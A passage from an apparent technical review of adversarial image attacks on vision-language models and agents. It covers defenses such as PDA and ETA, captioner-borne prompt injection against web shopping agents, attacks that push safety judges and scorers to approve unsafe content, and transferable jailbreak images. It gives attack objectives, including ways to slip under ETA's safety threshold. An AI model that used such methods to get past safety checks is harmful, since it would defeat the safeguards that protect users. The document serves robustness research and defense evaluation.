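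They then trained the defense with the published code and attacked it at ε = 8/255, adding one improvement at a time. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. CIFAR-100 is a harder set with 100 categories.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + optimizing without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
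| + EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more draws, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to PGD's 500 steps. This fits the calculation above, where many small steps did some of the averaging.

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, and the model became much easier to attack. That alone could have meant that CrossMax was what made the model robust. So they took the images they had optimized without CrossMax and gave them to the complete defense. If CrossMax had provided the robustness, these images should have failed. They worked better than images optimized directly against the complete defense, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradient. (Athalye and colleagues had needed to keep the real step in place when running the model. Here the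 attack worked with the step removed entirely during optimization.)

The five points that EoT appears to contribute understate the role of randomness, because the attack in the last row also used more draws, up to 100 per step. In a separate test on 32 images, the attack was much weaker with too few draws and did not consistently improve beyond 100.

A different attack, which some of the same researchers had developed separately, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%. Using the better of the two attacks for each image cut it to 10.9%. Both figures come from a corrected report, because a bug in an earlier version had allowed oversized perturbations. The defense provides some robustness, but far less than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for training on attacked images. The recognizable cat features were real, but small perturbations could still fool the model.

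### PDA asks several questions about one image

PDA (paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation), a defense that Xu and colleagues proposed for vision-language models, randomizes the text instead of the image. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini by default, rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answers all 15 using the image. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five results decides the final answer.

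For the soccer ball, "What shape is the ball?" might become questions about whether the object has corners, whether its outline is curved and whether any side is flat. GPT-4.1-mini writes these without access to the image, so a perturbation cannot influence them. Its instructions are to avoid specific nouns from the original question, such as by replacing "giraffe" with "long-necked animal", and to check important details more than once. Xu and colleagues expect that a perturbation fitted to one question will often fail on others.

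The main tests used white-box PGD on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model at ε = 2/255. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test | No defense, clean | PDA, clean | No defense, attacked | PDA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 86.2% | 87.1% | 44.5% | 75.4% |
| ImageNet-D | 62.5% | 75.8% | 24.8% | 57.0% |

On VQA-v2, PDA recovered most of the accuracy that the attack had removed, with no loss on clean images, which would be remarkable for a method that changes only text. On ImageNet-D, 13 points of the improvement also appear on clean images, and 57% accuracy may be little better than guessing. The benefit was much smaller for image captioning, where the similarity score for attacked images rose from 0.753 to 0.774, compared with 0.858 for clean images.

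PDA is slow. With the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, answering an ImageNet-D question took 15.5 seconds with PDA and 4.5 seconds without it. Lighter versions of PDA took between 5.5 and 10.5 seconds and kept much of the benefit.

Rewording alone does not explain the gains. Xu and colleagues also tested SemanticSmooth, an older defense that combines answers to ten reworded prompts. Its paraphrasing version raised accuracy under attack on VQA-v2 from 44.5% to only 45.2%. One light version of PDA instead changes the question itself, for example from a choice between jeans and a T-shirt to a choice between lower-body and upper-body clothing, and then takes a vote. In a separate comparison, it raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet-D from 26.8% to 57.0%. The perturbation seems to carry over to new wordings of the same question but much less to different questions. However, an attacker who expects different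 questions can include them in the optimization, and how well the defense holds up then depends on how well that works.

### When a vote helps

Like self-consistency, PDA takes a vote, and a vote can do harm once most of the individual answers are wrong. If each of five independent answers to a two-way question is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

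Raising e from 40% to 60% increases the vote's error rate from 32% to 68%, so a gain measured under a weak attack may not hold under a strong one.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely because PDA asks the same model every question about the same image. In the extreme case, the attack misleads every answer on 40% of the images and none on the rest. The vote is then wrong 40% of the time, the same as a single answer, so voting doesn't help.

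Xu and colleagues varied the number of paraphrases in two of the light versions of PDA. If answers were independent and each was wrong 40% of the time, going from three votes to nine would lower the majority vote's error rate from 35% to 27%. On ImageNet-D with LLaVA-1.5, the version that uses a majority vote was 49.2% accurate with three paraphrases, 53.2% with five and 52.2% with nine. The version in which a language model reviews all the answers together fell from 47.0% with three to 43.5% with nine. Xu and colleagues attribute this to longer prompts and lower-quality paraphrases. Accuracy would also level off if the answers tended to be wrong on the same images.

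Voting works better on open questions than on two-way choices, because wrong answers to an open question can differ from one another. If three wrong answers all differ, two matching correct ones can still win. An attacker who only wants to make the model wrong may scatter the wrong answers enough for this to happen, whereas an attacker who wants "Cube" every time would try to make them agree. Xu and colleagues' equation for their white-box attack only pushes the model away from the correct answer.

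### How strong were the attacks on PDA?

Xu and colleagues recognized that an attacker might follow only one random set of questions. They therefore used EoT to optimize images against PDA itself:

maximize over δ: E[L(f(x + δ; p, s), y)], subject to the budget

Here f is the whole PDA pipeline, p the random paraphrases, s the random split into sub-questions, and y the correct answer. The EoT attacks averaged over the paraphrases, the sub-questions, or both. The evaluation also included ordinary PGD with larger budgets. In the table, the EoT rows appear to use ε = 2/255, and each cell gives accuracy on VQA-v2, then on ImageNet-D.

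| Attack | No defense | PDA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 45% / 25% | 75% / 57% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 42% / 22% | 74% / 56% |
| PGD, ε = 6/255 | 40% / 19% | 74% / 53% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 39% / 17% | 72% / 54% |
| EoT over paraphrases | 41% / 20% | 72% / 53% |
| EoT over sub-questions | 40% / 23% | 70% / 55% |
| EoT over both | 42% / 21% | 74% / 54% |

The EoT results, in which PDA never lost more than five points, can't be taken at face value because something is wrong with the attacks. Plain LLaVA-1.5, the model with no defense, has no randomness to hide its gradient, and its encoder wasn't trained on attacked images. It should collapse at 8/255, but it still answered 39% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly.

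Other groups found almost no robustness in the same model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced the FARE encoder and attacked ordinary LLaVA-1.5 for comparison. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, introduced Delta2 and did the same with the same attack method. Their results for undefended LLaVA-1.5 on VQA-v2 look very different:

| Evaluation | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
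|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 86% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 71.5% | not tested | 0.3% | 0.0% |

McDonald and colleagues also list 0.0% for this model, at a budget of 4/255. Their figures match those of Schlarmann and colleagues on all four benchmarks they list, so this is probably the same measurement and not further confirmation.

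Clean accuracy differs by more than ten points between the two evaluations, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used easier questions or scored the answers differently. That could explain some of the gap under attack, but hardly the difference between 39% and 0%. The attack methods are a more likely explanation. VQA-v2 has ten human answers per question, several of which may earn credit, so an attack that pushes the model away from one accepted answer can leave it with another. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 100 steps against each of the five most common answers, using a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and stopped working on a question once its score reached zero. On the remaining questions, they ran a more precise attack that took more compute, then tried to make the model say "Maybe" or "Word". Xu and colleagues do not report how many PGD steps they used.

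An undefended model can look robust simply because the attack ran for too few steps, especially at small perturbation budgets. In another experiment, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-1.5 output exact sentences at ε = 2/255. The attack succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and 100% of the time with 10,000.

Xu and colleagues' results contain further signs of a weak attack. Quadrupling the budget lowered the undefended model's accuracy on VQA-v2 by only six points, and Athalye and colleagues list a lack of response to larger budgets among the symptoms of a failing attack. Images optimized against PDA reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 40% to 42%, while ordinary PGD at the same budget reduced it only to 45%. PGD should have done at least as well, because it targeted the undefended model directly. In the comparison of light versions, Ovis2, a model with no special protection,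 still answered 88.0% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly under attack.

The joint EoT attack, which averages over both PDA's random paraphrases and its random sub-questions, left accuracy on VQA-v2 at 74%. Attacks that averaged over only one of them left it lower, at 72% and 70%, although the joint attack should have been the strongest. The differences are small and may be chance, or the joint attack may have averaged too few readings. Varying both parts of the text makes each reading noisier, so the joint attack needs more draws to find the same direction, and Xu and colleagues do not say how many they used.

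PDA also has a shattered gradient. Nobody can compute the gradient of the full pipeline, because GPT-4.1-mini's weights are not public and a majority vote has no useful slope. Xu and colleagues must have replaced or skipped these steps, but they do not describe how. One reasonable substitute would be to drop the vote and maximize the model's total loss over many sub-questions, treating its answers on the clean image as the correct ones.

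A weak attack can make every method in a comparison look more robust than it is. Xu and colleagues measured 70.3% accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 with a FARE encoder on VQA-v2 at 2/255, slightly below PDA's 75.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues used a stronger attack at the same budget and measured 34.9% or 40.7%, depending on the version of FARE. PDA's lead over a robust encoder might therefore grow, disappear or reverse under a stronger attack.

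These results leave PDA's robustness to informed attackers unproven, but none of them shows an attack that breaks it. Bailey and colleagues' Eiffel Tower test suggests that misleading a model on many questions at once is harder, so PDA may well raise the budget an attacker needs. Xu and colleagues also report gains on closed models, using images optimized on LLaVA. To find out how much protection remains, someone would need to find an attack that reduces plain LLaVA-1.5 to almost 0% and then adapt it to PDA.

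Such an attacker might not need to handle the random text, because LLaVA's encoder gives the same output for all 15 questions. The attacker can optimize the image to make that output resemble the encoding of a different picture, and the gradient for this goal contains no randomness. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used this method to make images that could mislead Qwen3-VL on several questions at once. Xu and colleagues do not report a white-box attack of this kind on PDA.

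## Search and self-checking pipelines

PDA combines its answers by majority vote. A system can instead use best-of-N, which generates several candidates, scores each one and keeps the best. Software agents can similarly review a finished attempt and try again, or compare several possible actions before taking one. In these pipelines, a separate component can check and overrule the model's answer, unlike when a model only reasons for longer within a single answer. But that component may also depend on the image the attacker changed.

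### Reward-guided answers

*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) combines best-of-N with two safety checks. First, CLIP measures how closely the image matches a text listing kinds of unsafe content. The model then answers normally, and a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, rates the reply for safety. The reward model reads only text. ETA intervenes if CLIP's similarity score is at least 0.16 and the reward model's rating is 0.06 or lower. Otherwise, the user receives the original answer.

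When ETA intervenes, it starts a new reply with "As an AI assistant," and builds it one sentence at a time. The model proposes five candidates for each sentence, and ETA keeps the one with the highest score:

score(x, oᵢ) = (1/i) · CLIP(x, oᵢ) + R(o₁ … oᵢ)

Here x is the image, oᵢ is the i-th sentence, CLIP(x, oᵢ) measures how well that sentence matches the image, and R is the reward model's rating of the reply so far. Only R scores the first sentence. The search is needed because, after a cautious opening, the model often refused but then wrote "However" and gave the harmful content. On one set of harmful requests, the opening alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's share of unsafe replies from 46.0% to 30.9%, and adding the search lowered it to 17.0%.

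The table compares the share of unsafe replies from LLaVA-1.5 under ETA and under ECSO, an older method. With ECSO, the model checks its own answer and, if the answer seems unsafe, replaces the image with a written caption and tries again.

| Test | No defense | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 40.5% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| FigStep | 58.6% | 37.4% | 7.8% |
| Optimized image plus a text suffix | 97.5% | 95.0% | 22.5% |

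The last row uses an image that Qi and colleagues optimized with no limit on the perturbation, and its percentages are consistent with just 40 requests. ECSO's self-check must have caught most of the harmful replies there, because the unsafe share was 25.0% when Ding and colleagues kept that check but used ETA's method to rewrite the answer. ECSO therefore failed mainly at the second attempt to answer, perhaps because the text suffix was still in the request.

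ETA's apparently strong result came against an attacker who had not prepared for it. The test appears to have used the same image for every request, so CLIP's score was the same every time. That score must have been above the 0.16 threshold, or ETA would never have intervened. An attacker who pushed it below 0.16 would have kept ETA from intervening throughout the test. CLIP's weights are public and its similarity score is differentiable, so the attacker could add the score to the attack's loss.

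ETA could close this gap by intervening when either check raises an alarm. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, that version lowered the share of unsafe responses from 17.0% to 11.7%, but accuracy on questions about text in ordinary images fell from 58.2% to 55.1%.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Immune*, moved the scoring inside the reply, where it affects every token. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) gives the rule as

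score(y) = log p(y | x, q, reply so far) + λ · R(y)

where y is a candidate for the next token, q is the question, R is a safety reward and λ sets its weight. Suppose the model considers "Sure" ten times as likely as "Sorry", a gap of 2.3 on the log scale. If the reward favors "Sorry" by 3 and λ is 1, "Sorry" wins. An attacker who makes "Sure" more than 20 times as likely reverses the result.

If the reward depends only on text, it works like the fixed handicap in the linear example, except that the attacker has to overcome it at every harmful token, which should make it harder to beat than a warning in the prompt. But the system rates only a handful of likely tokens at each step, so if an image keeps all refusals out of that group, the reward has no safe token to promote. If the reward also takes the image into account, the attacker's pixels affect both terms. Immune tests the defense on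 fixed datasets, without attackers who knew about it.

A safety reward would not flag "Cube" either. If the attack has also changed CLIP's embedding of the picture, ETA's image-matching term may give a higher score to a sentence about a cube.

### Where gradients stop

Sampling, ranking and selection all interrupt the gradient, much as rounding pixel values does. A small pixel change usually leaves the sampled token and the top-ranked candidate the same, so PGD applied to the finished output makes no progress. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on text attacks against agents, notes that tool calls are not differentiable either. It assumes an attacker who can query the agent repeatedly and observe what happens.

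The components that read the image still have gradients of their own. An attacker can fix the text of a bad candidate a and a good candidate b, then solve

maximize over δ: log p(a | x + δ) + β · [S(x + δ, a) − S(x + δ, b)]

Here S is the scorer and β balances the two goals. The first term makes the model propose the bad candidate more often, and the second makes the scorer prefer it. Both have ordinary gradients because a and b stay fixed during the optimization, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through a random draw or a ranking. If the scorer reads only text, the second term is constant, and the attacker has to make nearly every candidate bad.

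The image encoder is an even simpler target. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports an attack on the encoder alone that made a model describe a military tank as an ambulance. If the model and the scorer share an encoder, both receive the altered embeddings.

### A sound scorer and a misled one

Suppose an altered image makes an agent propose a bad action 20% of the time, and the agent draws five candidates. A sound scorer always prefers a good action, so a bad one gets through only when all five are bad. A misled scorer always prefers a bad action and picks one whenever any of the five is bad:

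- Sound scorer: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.03%
- Misled scorer: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672, or 67%

Without the search, the agent would take a bad action 20% of the time. Drawing more candidates lowers that rate if the scorer is sound but raises it if the scorer is misled. Even a sound scorer offers limited protection against a strong attack on the model. If each candidate is bad 90% of the time, all five are bad 59% of the time.

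These figures are calculated for five independent candidates, with the same 20% risk per candidate on every altered image. As with PDA's answers, real candidates tend to fail together, which narrows the gap between the two scorers. If half the images carry a 40% risk per candidate and the other half carry none, a sound scorer lets the attack through on 0.5% of images and a misled one on 46%.

### Attacks on web agents

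Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, measured how such scorers behave in agents that browse websites. They wrote 200 tasks for a test environment with a classifieds site, a shopping site and a forum. In each task, an honest user gives the agent a goal while an attacker, such as a seller on the site, wants it to do something else, like add a particular product to the cart or report the wrong color. A script checks whether the attacker succeeded.

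The attacker could change only one image, such as a photograph of their own product, and could shift each color value by at most 16/256. That image took up less than 5% of the pixels on the page. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that an agent had already solved without an attack. They started each test on the page with the altered image, so the success rates apply to agents that have already reached the attacker's listing.

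Many of these agents use a captioner, a small open model that describes each image in words for the main language model. Wu and colleagues ran white-box PGD on the captioner to make it produce text of their choice. For one altered photograph of a jet ski, it produced a caption describing the jet ski as the cheapest item on the page at $500, with an instruction to ignore the listed price of $3,500. The attack succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V as the main model and 31% with GPT-4o. It needed no gradients from either closed model, because the captioner turned the perturbation into ordinary text.

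To find out where an attack gains or loses strength, Wu and colleagues drew each agent as a graph. The nodes are components, and each edge carries one component's output to the next. An edge e has the weight

λ(e) = E[A(c)]

where c is the output on that edge and A(c) is the highest attack success rate that c could cause if nothing further along were attacked. For a caption, A(c) is 1 if a model that followed it perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

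Suppose 80% of captions contain the attacker's instruction and the main model follows it half the time. The edge leaving the captioner has a weight of 0.8 and the edge leaving the main model has a weight of 0.4, because the main model blocked half of the attack. Researchers can reuse the weights for other agents that share the same earlier components instead of repeating those tests. In the real attack on GPT-4o, the weight fell from 0.92 after the captioner to 0.31 after the main model.

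### Evaluators and value functions

Wu and colleagues then added two kinds of scorer to the GPT-4o agent. In the reflexion agent, an evaluator examines the finished attempt. If it rejects the attempt, it explains what went wrong, and the agent tries once more. In the tree-search agent, the main model proposes up to three actions at each step, and a value function picks the most promising.

A component counted as attacked if it received captions from the attacked captioner, and as clean if it received correct captions. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

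| Setup | Reflexion agent | Tree-search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main model attacked, no scorer | 31% | 31% |
| Main model attacked, scorer clean | 25% | 26% |
| Both attacked | 36% | 38% |
| Only the scorer attacked | 8% | 8% |

A clean scorer helped, but an attacked one left the agent worse off than having no scorer. The paper's summaries of these changes don't quite agree. The introduction gives a 23% relative reduction for the clean evaluator, but a fall from 31% to 25% is 19%. The abstract gives relative increases of 15% for the attacked evaluator and 20% for the attacked value function, while the introduction gives 20% for the evaluator. The rates in the table imply 16% for the evaluator and 23% for the value function. The exact sizes are uncertain because, with 200 tasks, gaps of five to seven points are only 10 to 14 tasks.

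The graph shows how the evaluator made things worse. It approved a hijacked first attempt in 18% of tasks with correct captions and 21% with false ones. With false captions, its comment also steered the second attempt toward the attacker's goal in another 6% of tasks, while none of its comments served the attacker when captions were correct. The attacker needed no extra work, since an agent that uses one captioner throughout would pass the same false caption to both components.

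These changes are much smaller than the scorer example suggests. If three independent candidates were each bad 31% of the time, a sound value function would pick a bad one 3% of the time, and a misled value function would do so 67% of the time. The measured rates were 26% and 38%. This could be because the candidates tend to fail together, or because the value function was neither fully sound nor fully misled.

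Wu and colleagues found the scorer harder to attack than the main model, but warned that stronger attacks could change this. Their false captions were not optimized to raise the scorer's ratings. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct attack on models that rate images from 0 to 100, running 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 on 750 unsafe images. The attack pushed the judge to answer "Yes" when asked whether the image showed various details of a harmless scene. It also moved the judge's internal state toward the average for high-scoring images.

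With a short safety prompt in place, the attack raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average safety rating for these unsafe images from 27.9 to 83.3, while random noise raised it only to 33.1. Splitting the safety rules into separate questions and combining the answers did not prevent the attack, which raised the combined score from 81.8 to 98.7. The attack raised LLaVA-1.5's rating with the short prompt only from 78.1 to 80.3, but LLaVA had already rated the images as fairly safe.

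The images made on Qwen also raised the score given by a dedicated safety reward model built on Qwen, from 34.8 to 61.7. In a separate test where GPT-5 rated image quality, similar attacks changed the average score by less than one point. Wang and colleagues tested models that judge images, not scorers that choose between replies, so their results show only that a scorer that reads the image is a realistic target.

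### Simple defenses for web agents

Wu and colleagues also tried several defenses against the captioner attack on GPT-4o:

- A safety prompt told the model to trust the images over their captions and ignore instructions found on the page. It did not lower the 31% success rate, and neither did a stricter version that told the model to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict.
- Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text lowered the rate to 27.5%. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning of a false caption also keeps the false claim.
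- A consistency check had GPT-4o caption each image separately and replace any caption that disagreed. This lowered the rate to almost zero.

The consistency check worked because the attacker had optimized the image for a different captioner. Wu and colleagues also tested a transfer attack, optimized on several CLIP models, that put the attacker's content into 38% of GPT-4o's own captions. They therefore give 38% as an upper bound on that attack's success against the check. An agent that used GPT-4o's captions from the start was hijacked in 19% of tasks, which may be closer to the attack's actual success rate against the check. The check also requires many model calls, since each image needs its own and 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

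Safety prompts have done somewhat better against deception that a person could see. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with fake interface elements, such as forged system alerts. Attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time, and a prompt that put safety first reduced the success rate but did not stop every attack.

### Tests with informed attackers

Few published studies test a search-based or reward-guided defense against an attacker who optimizes pixels against that specific defense. Wu and colleagues come closest, but they gave the scorer existing false captions instead of optimizing an image against the whole agent. Most other evidence comes from related defenses.

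*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested ECSO on GPT-4o-mini with 50 harmful requests disguised as code. The attack succeeded 78% of the time without the defense and 6% with it. An attacker who knew that ECSO would caption the image raised the rate to 24% by supplying a picture whose caption contained an order not to refuse. Most of these successes were code outlines with little harmful content, so the true rate was probably lower. Adding a second trick reduced the success rate to 2%, because the pushy wording prompted refusals. These results favor ECSO, but the attacker chose the picture by its caption and did not optimize any pixels.

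*AVERT* (2026) describes a pixel attack on a pipeline that checks and regenerates answers. The AVERT pipeline looks for anomalies in the model's internal activity. If it flags an answer, it removes the anomalous part and has the model answer again. The informed attacker optimizes a single image to produce the target answer both in the normal pass and after the removal, by minimizing the sum of the losses for the two passes. A second version also keeps the answer below the thresholds that trigger the removal. Both versions target Qwen2-VL at ε = 16/255. An attacker could adapt this approach to ETA by adding CLIP's score to the loss.

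A more promising way to protect a scorer is to give it evidence that the attacker's pixels can't change. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) describes an agent that may act only when separate programs confirm the relevant facts, for example from the web page's code. After fixes aimed at known weaknesses, none of 1,700 attacks on these programs got an unsupported action approved. In a separate stress test of the program that reads the page, none of 493 attacks on the page's content succeeded, but 428 of 600 attacks on its structure and metadata did.

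Such a check could have caught the jet ski's false price, because the real price was in the listing. An answer about what a photograph shows often can't be checked this way, because the photograph is the only record.

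## Attacks on models whose weights are hidden

Most people use vision-language models through a website or a paid interface, and the companies behind these models keep the weights private. Outsiders can't compute gradients without the weights, so they have to use repeated queries or a transfer attack.

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can estimate its gradient through queries, but only slowly. If a service returns a score with each answer, the attacker can shift the image slightly in a random direction and measure how the score changes, which gives the slope in that direction only. After k such tests on an image with n pixel values, the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of about √(k/n) with the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match. For LLaVA-1.5's 338,688 values, 1,000 tests give about 0.05. Practical methods such as the Square Attack do better by changing whole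 blocks of pixels together, but they still send many nearly identical images, which a provider can limit or flag. A transfer attack avoids these repeated queries because the attacker does all the optimization on their own computer.

### Why perturbations transfer

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write the usual form of a targeted transfer attack as

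minimize over δ: Σₘ Dₘ( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each fₘ is an open image encoder, and Dₘ measures how far apart two images are in that encoder's output. To make a model mistake a ball for a cube, the attacker changes the photograph of the ball until several encoders give it an output close to that of a photograph of a cube. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder lowers only one term of the sum, so the optimization favors changes that affect all the encoders.

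The attack works on an unseen model if that model has learned similar features. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured this similarity by giving the same 1,000 captioned images to different models and computing

CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / ( ‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖ )

Here A and B are the two models' feature matrices, with one row per image and each column centered on zero. The result is 1 if both models arrange the images in the same pattern, apart from rotation and scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Two CLIP encoders resembled the encoders of two other open models, and some of the closest matches were a few layers before the last. This comparison used ordinary images, so it shows that the models organize images similarly but does not show that the same perturbations fool them.

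*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports more direct evidence from attacks on agents that shop within a price limit. Images optimized on a single open model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on which open model was used. Using both models raised this to 41%, and adding two more raised it to 45%. In a preliminary test on individual encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder but 39% to 52% of the time on three others.

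### The search for transferable jailbreaks

Jailbreak images have proved much harder to transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). Every image they optimized against a single model jailbroke that model, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on the others, even when the models shared an image encoder or a language model. Optimizing images against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. Those images jailbroke all eight models but still failed on models outside the group.

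Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. In a test of four models that started from identical components and differed only in some of their training data, an image made on one raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was 87.5%. Additional training weakened the effect. Attacking eight models closely related to a target brought the target's score near its maximum, but outsiders rarely have access to that many close variants of a commercial model.

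Two models started from the same components, but only one had its projector trained first with the language model held fixed. Attack images made on the other model did not transfer to it at all. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image features enter the language model matters a great deal. This could explain why attacks that mislead a model about a picture's content transfer better than jailbreaks. Misleading a model only requires changing features that many encoders share, while a jailbreak also depends on how a particular language model reacts to those features.

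Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that an image has so many adjustable values that the optimizer can easily find a solution that works only on the models it was given. They suggested that constraining the image might help jailbreaks transfer, and did not claim that transferable jailbreaks were impossible.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, took this approach with an attack called UltraBreak. They blame earlier failures on overfitting to the surrogate. UltraBreak favors patterns that survive small transformations of the image and rewards replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. They optimized a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on other models. The table shows how often those models complied with harmful requests.

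| Requests | Models | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Five open models | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | Five open models | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Five open models | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| Mixed subset | GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Mixed subset | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Mixed subset | Claude-3-haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

The overfitting explanation has good support. Without the constraints on the image, UltraBreak succeeded more often on its surrogate (90% instead of 82% on SafeBench) but less often on other models (52% instead of 72%). But relying on one surrogate can't be the whole problem, because Schaeffer and colleagues' images overfitted to eight models at once, while UltraBreak's images transferred from one.

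The results on closed models are much weaker. All three closed models are small, inexpensive versions, and the percentages are consistent with about 50 requests each, so the image added only five to seven successes per model. Some of UltraBreak's effect also comes from the accompanying text, which succeeded 25% of the time by itself on AdvBench. On one LLaVA model, the text did almost as well without the image (91%) as with it (93%). UltraBreak also doesn't keep its perturbations within a small budget, and its images show visible, text-like shapes that might alert an honest user but would not bother a malicious one.

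Commercial services usually add system prompts and content filters to the model's own safety training. In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such combinations with an attack that joins an optimized image to two kinds of adversarial text. It succeeded 58.5% of the time across 17 open and commercial models and 52.8% on the commercial ones. GPTFuzzer, an older text attack, had a 0% success rate against GPT-4.1, which Yang and colleagues attribute to content moderation. The safeguards stopped a known attack but often failed against one built to get past each layer. The 52.8% rate is for all three parts of the attack combined, so it doesn't show how often the image would succeed alone.

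### Changing what a closed model sees

Attacks that only change what a picture appears to show now transfer well to other models. Nie and colleagues optimized images on three CLIP encoders at ε = 16/255 and tested them on 24 models that they had not queried during optimization. Their attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Across six commercial models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% to 47.7% when ε was reduced from 16/255 to 8/255.

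"Success" here means that a language model compared the description of the altered image with a description of the target picture and rated their similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A partial match can be enough. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results at a stricter threshold of 0.8. Both evaluations include Zhao and colleagues' transfer attack:

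| Model | Success, threshold 0.5 | Average similarity | Success, threshold 0.8 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.5% | 0.49 | 5.5% | 0.35 |
| Claude 4.6 | 76.4% | 0.64 | 21.5% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 66.7% | 0.58 | 11.1% | 0.40 |

The threshold can't explain the whole difference, because average similarity doesn't depend on it and was also lower in the stricter evaluation. The images, the attack's settings or the judge must have differed too.

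Question-answering accuracy can be measured without choosing a threshold. On VQA-v2, Nie and colleagues' attack lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 69.6% to 21.9%, and the average across six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. The attack also worked in a content moderation test, where GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the original images from four unsafe categories but 9.1% of the altered versions.

More reasoning did not reliably protect the model. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. The rise could be chance if the test used 100 images, which would fit these percentages, but there is no sign of the steep decline that Zaremba and colleagues found for text attacks.

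The perturbations can also survive whatever processing a consumer website applies to uploads. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT, Gemini and Claude models, all in their ordinary browser versions, describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

An attack can change a model's answer without inserting the words the attacker chose. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) added perturbations to ordinary photographs to make models output a chosen phrase, then compared 6,615 pairs of answers, with and without the perturbation, from four open models. The wording changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, but any trace of the attacker's content appeared in only 0.76%, and the phrase itself in two pairs. The 66.4% is an average across models that differed sharply, since BLIP-2's answers never changed and the other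 three models' answers almost always did. An attack success rate on a closed model is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts any change in the answer, traces of the attacker's content, or the exact phrase.

### Paraphrase and voting on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

Xu and colleagues tested PDA, their defense that asks several questions and combines the answers, on three closed commercial models. They made the adversarial images with white-box PGD on LLaVA and sent them unchanged to the three models. The table shows the share of correct answers without and with PDA.

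| Model | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 → 0.76 | 0.81 → 0.90 |
| Claude | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.82 → 0.88 |
| Gemini | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.76 → 0.86 |

PDA helped in all six cases. But Xu and colleagues don't report how these models did on the clean images, so nobody can tell how much damage the attack caused or how much of it PDA undid. The protection that PDA gives GPT-5 on ImageNet-D is

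(0.76 − 0.67) − (PDA's gain on clean images)

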